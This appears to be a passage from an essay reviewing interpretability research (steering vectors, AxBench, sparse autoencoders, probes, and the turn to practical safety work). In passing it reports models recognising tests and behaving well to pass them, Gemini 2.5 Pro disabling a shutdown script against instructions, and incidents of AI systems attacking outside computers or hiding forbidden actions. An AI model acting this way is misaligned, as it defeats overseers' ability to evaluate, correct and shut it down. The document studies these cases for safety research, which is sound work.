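If the means are (2, 3) and (1, 1), the difference is (1, 2), which the researcher scales to length 1.

The strength α takes some tuning. If it is too small, the concept doesn't appear in the text, and if it is too large, the text stops making sense or no longer answers the question. Several studies have found this trade-off between controlling a model and preserving its abilities, for SAEs and for other steering methods.

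### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with the ordinary ways of controlling a model, prompting and fine-tuning. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models and asked the models to follow everyday instructions while bringing in the concept. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

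score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0, so a model that only repeats the name of the bridge scores 0. For every method, the researchers chose the best strength on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

Prompting did best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. The only other method that competed with them was one that Wu and colleagues designed, which trains a single direction for both detection and steering. Simple methods such as difference-in-means did best at detecting whether a text contained the concept, which fits the results on harmful intent. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means at both tasks.

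The test took its concepts from the labels of SAE items, but this doesn't necessarily favour SAEs. The labels describe the texts that activate an item, and an item can respond to a concept without producing it when a researcher boosts it. Later work supports this explanation. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose and describe the items, and SAEs then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) predicted which items would steer the model from their connections to later parts of the model instead of the texts that activate them.

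Jørgensen and Hansen call their result a partial rebuttal, which seems fair. Even if SAEs matched LoRA, they would still rank below prompting in Wu and colleagues' comparison, and needing labelled examples removes much of their appeal. SAEs have had some narrow successes, though. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions (compact search patterns) in code. Of the methods they compared, SAEs best balanced control with preserving the model's abilities.

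### Steering where a prompt is not enough

AxBench tests steering on behaviour that a user can simply ask for, such as mentioning a bridge. The case for steering is stronger where asking doesn't work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

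A prompt that assures the model it is not in a test might only make it more likely to treat the prompt as one, and a heat map could at most identify the phrases that revealed the test. Editing those phrases is a reasonable alternative, but each test needs its own edits, while the same vector can be used for all of them. The true rate could be higher than 8%, because the vector only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. Subtracting a vector can also disturb a model in other ways, and a comparison with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the rise is specific to this one. SAEs, which researchers had hoped would supply cleaner directions, did not outperform the simple steering vector here.

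Researchers have also begun to use directions during training. One method removes the directions for an unwanted concept during fine-tuning, so that the model has to learn the task without that concept. Preventative steering instead adds the vector for an unwanted trait during training and leaves it out afterwards, so that training shifts the weights less towards the trait. Google DeepMind's team finds this area exciting but notes that strong enough training pressure defeats all such methods, and that they have to compete with simply improving the training data.

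### Whether a network reduces to readable mechanisms

These tools need a direction that works, but not a full account of the network. Some critics conclude that the full account was a mistaken goal from the start. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compare neural networks with the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking individual molecules. In such systems, huge numbers of weak interactions produce patterns visible only at a higher level.

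Hendrycks and Hiscott's most specific argument is that advanced models are too large to explain briefly. Such a model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can hold perhaps a paragraph of explanation in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed the model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton making a similar point in 2018, that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. A short explanation must therefore leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

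They also cite disappointing results. In a study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, researchers spent months identifying components for a single task, and these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In another case, a neuron in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers examined it on a different dataset.

The argument about size is convincing against a short description of a whole model, but it doesn't rule out a short description of one behaviour. Studying the circuit that closes brackets in a small weight-sparse model even let researchers predict an unusual case, the model's failure on long nested lists. A full description also doesn't have to fit in one person's memory if software can search and check it. The historical record is less damning than Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest, because they count saliency maps, which don't aim to recover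 mechanisms. They also report that these maps barely change when researchers randomise a network's layers, which is true of Guided Backprop but not of plain gradients.

Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which looks inside models at patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to detect or change properties such as honesty. Its tools are much like linear probes and steering vectors.

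### The turn to measurable usefulness

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar position from within the field. They announced that they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and were instead working on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. They argued that each project should have a "proxy task", an objective test whose results would change the researchers' minds about whether they were making progress.

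They drew this lesson largely from their own work on SAEs. For much of 2024 they judged SAE designs by how well the designs reconstructed activations with a given number of active items. Designs improved on this measure, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. Tests such as detecting harmful intent were far more informative. The team now considers SAEs a good tool for finding unexpected things in a model, but a poor choice when researchers already know what they are looking for.

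One research team advises starting with the simplest method. In a test where Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through mathematics problems, it sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need access to its activations.

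Critics object that this approach can crowd out deeper work. One commenter on the essay pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though they disagree among themselves about how many, and they think too many already do. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that research on internals carries extra burdens yet has to outperform methods without them, so work survives by winning that comparison, whether or not it explains anything. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* accepts the general approach but finds no explanation of how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. Nanda and colleagues themselves warn that a lie detector that recognises only open admissions could do very well on a benchmark but miss real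 deception.

Anthropic's team long aimed mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Lindsey writes that over the past year it too has shifted towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include the decline of written reasoning and real incidents in which AI systems attacked outside computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was representing when it acted. The two teams differ somewhat in method. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey prefers to explore freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a check at the end.

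### The remaining case for full understanding

Nanda once hoped for much more. Introducing an interview with him, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead, and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. In an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that working out how models operate is of overriding importance, and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

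The best reason to keep the larger goal of explaining nearly all of a network is that partial methods cover only the problems that someone has thought of or happened to find. A probe can detect harmful intent almost perfectly and still reveal nothing about other kinds of fault. Researchers would need the fuller explanation to rule out unknown faults.

In October 2026, Cammarata claimed that most neurons have one main function, which made this goal look nearer to many people. Dean Ball of OpenAI suggested that the claim might mark one of the most important days in the history of deep learning. Interpretability researchers were mostly calmer, according to a remark Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz himself considers the work an important update that makes some tasks look easier, but he does not think it shows that interpretability will soon be solved. That seems right, because readable neurons would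 remove one obstacle to a full account but leave the interactions between hundreds of thousands of them to be explained. Anthropic's team announced its change of priorities only weeks after Cammarata's claim.

### What understanding adds to a probe that works

An operator who wants to block harmful requests can use a probe without knowing why it works, as long as the requests resemble those in the tests. But because of the question marks in Smith and colleagues' uncleaned prompts, a probe trained on them could have scored well by partly detecting questions, and testing it on similar prompts would not have revealed the mistake. Knowing what a probe responds to helps people predict where it will fail.

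Understanding a model's internals can also suggest what to monitor. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already suspect the problem. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs have a mixed record because they are powerful for discovering unknown concepts but weaker for acting on known ones. The evidence that they are powerful for discovery is patchy. In the tests on models with planted faults, an SAE led investigators to a hidden bias against AI regulation but helped little on average.

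A warning doesn't explain its cause, which developers need to know to choose a response. If a model inserts a security flaw into important code, for example, they need to know whether it was sabotage or confusion. Google DeepMind's team thinks interpretability is better for gathering evidence about a single incident like this than for proving that a model is safe in general, because its explanations are rarely complete or precise. The University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* (2026) describes a framework that judges explanations by their accuracy, completeness, consistency, testability and clarity, so an explanation of one incident can be accurate and testable even if it is incomplete.

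The Gemini case shows that reading the model's text and editing the prompt can sometimes be enough to explain its behaviour. This is harder when the text leaves out the reason. A simple language detector could have caught the Russian replies from the early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but descriptions of the model's activations led researchers to the cause.
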